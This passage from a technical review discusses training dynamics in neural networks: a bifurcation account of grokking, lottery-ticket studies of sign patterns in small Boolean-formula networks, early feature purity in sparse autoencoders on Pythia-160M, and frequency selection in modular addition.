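A small difference between the centres can then grow into separate clusters, a change called a pitchfork bifurcation. In the main grokking runs, this happened at about step 37, before the network had memorized its training data.

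According to the study, the network then stays at a saddle point until weight decay moves it away. But the instability is in the clustering model attached to the network, and a saddle point there doesn't imply that the network's own weights are at one. Runs without weight decay also crossed the threshold at about the same step, so crossing it doesn't identify which networks will grok. Forecasting the delay depends mainly on knowing the weight decay and having already measured its effect.

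### Features as tickets

Two studies from May 2026 apply the lottery idea to the features a network represents. Bebchuk and Shavit knew which sign patterns encode each clause of their Boolean formulas, so before training they could count the wrong signs at each possible location.

One set of experiments compared different ways of using 256 first-layer weights. A ticket here is a mask chosen by training a dense network with 32 neurons and keeping half of its weights. The last column gives the share of locations ending up with a correct pattern that had started with at most one wrong sign.

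| Network | First-layer weights | Test accuracy | Nearly correct at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, dense | 256 | 70.7% | 61% |
| 32 neurons, random mask | 256 | 73.6% | 55% |
| 32 neurons, ticket with initial weights | 256 | 76.7% | 69% |
| 32 neurons, ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 256 | 76.9% | 79% |
| 32 neurons, dense | 512 | 77.1% | 59% |

The random mask, the most useful baseline, outperformed the narrow network, so part of the benefit comes from spreading the same number of weights over more neurons. The ticket scored 3 points higher than the random mask. Over all locations, the two masks left the same share of nearly correct patterns, about 37%, so the ticket's advantage came from where those patterns were.

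This result makes the lottery more concrete, but the dense network reached the highest accuracy in the table with a fairly low share of nearly correct locations, so a good starting pattern helps but is not necessary. In wider networks with 128 to 256 neurons, all the methods for choosing masks came close to the maximum accuracy. Bebchuk and Shavit stress that their explanation covers small networks computing Boolean formulas, and that extending it to larger models is future work. They expect the sign patterns to be specific to this task.

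*Feature Lottery?* trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of one layer of Pythia-160M, a language model whose weights stayed fixed. It measured each feature's purity, the share of its 100 most strongly activating tokens that belong to the same part of speech. The main autoencoder had 2,048 features and trained for 20,000 steps. Features in the top tenth at step 1,000, or 5% of training, had an average purity of 0.82 at the end, compared with 0.47 for those in the bottom tenth.

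Features chosen without looking at their early purity had an average purity of 0.58 in the one run for which the study reports this figure. This is a better baseline for a claim about prediction than the 0.22 that random tokens would give, which is too easy to beat. The top tenth of features by early purity had an advantage of about 0.24, so the early ranking is useful. The result held at dictionary sizes from 256 to 8,192 features and when the study compared only features that respond to similarly common tokens.

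The study reports that a feature's early concentration of activity did not predict its final purity, and presents this as evidence against a trivial explanation. The result shows that not every early property predicts purity, but it leaves open the simpler explanation that purity changes slowly, so that early and final values would be similar with or without a bifurcation. The theory predicts a positive correlation between early and final purity, but not its size.

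The study calls its analogy with lottery tickets weak, partly because the ranking becomes informative only after the transition begins, not at initialization. Purity measures only one kind of interpretability, since a feature that responds to names or particular phrases may be meaningful without matching a part of speech.

### Where both accounts can hold

In modular addition, the two accounts mostly explain different outcomes. One such outcome is which frequency a neuron learns. Suppose we relabel every number by doubling it modulo 23. Correct sums stay correct, because 2x + 2y = 2(x + y). The relabelling only rearranges the network's weights, but it turns a wave of frequency 1 into one of frequency 2. Since 23 is prime, relabellings of this kind can turn any frequency into any other.

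Over the full set of pairs, matching solutions at different frequencies therefore have exactly the same loss and LLC. Whether a neuron adopts frequency 3 or frequency 7 depends on the initial sizes and phases, not on free energy. With a random subset of the pairs, the symmetry is only approximate, so the data may also slightly favour some frequencies.

The other choice is between memorizing and general solutions. The initial frequencies explain little about this choice, because the leading ones are already emerging while the network memorizes. A difference in complexity could explain why the general solution is preferable once both fit the training data, but LLC experiments have not yet tested this directly. Weight decay also favors the general solution, and in runs that varied its strength, it strongly affected the delay before generalization.

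Initialization can therefore select the frequencies while a bias toward simpler solutions favours the general rule over memorization. The stronger lottery claim, that a network succeeds because it happened to contain a good ticket, fits this task less well. In a wide network every frequency dominates in some neurons, and whether the network generalizes within a given number of steps depends heavily on the data and the weight decay.
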